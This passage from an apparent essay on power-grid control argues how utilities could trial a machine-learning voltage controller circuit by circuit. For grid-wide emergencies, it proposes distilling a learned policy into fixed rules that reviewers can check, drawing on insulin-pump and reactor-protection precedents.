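The local voltage controller shares most of the features that made the other cases acceptable. A utility could run it in simulation, test it with hardware, and then let it control one circuit with a cap on each action. If the voltage there leaves the normal range three times a day, the controller meets about 1,100 demands in a year. A year without a severe error would put its failure rate below about one in 365 demands, if the excursions differ enough to count as separate demands. That is a weak limit, but a failure during the trial would affect only one circuit, and a simple controller could take over. The utility could then extend the controller to more circuits, as researchers extended automated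 insulin from hospitals to homes.

The insulin precedent is less reassuring if the utility installs the same software on thousands of circuits, where the controllers could interact or fail together. It doesn't cover this case well, because one patient's pump cannot change another patient's glucose.

A grid-wide emergency controller lacks most of these protections. It acts in the conditions that the tokamak controller learned to avoid. Like a reactor protection system, it must respond to rare events that engineers have to simulate, but it cannot make the grid safe by shutting it down. It also has no equivalent of a first hospital trial with a few patients. If a utility let it disconnect only 5 megawatts at one substation during a real emergency, the test would show that the measurements and commands work, but little about whether disconnecting 1,000 megawatts in the pattern the controller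 chose would have stopped the collapse.

Existing remedial action schemes are the best precedent for an emergency controller, and they suggest a way to use machine learning with less new evidence. Engineers could train a policy in simulation, study which actions it selects, and turn the useful ones into a short list of fixed rules. They could then submit those rules for review like any other scheme. The rules would lose some of the policy's advantage, because a short list can't adapt to every combination of loads and outages. But reviewers could simulate every case on the list, and the neural network would never have authority over the grid.
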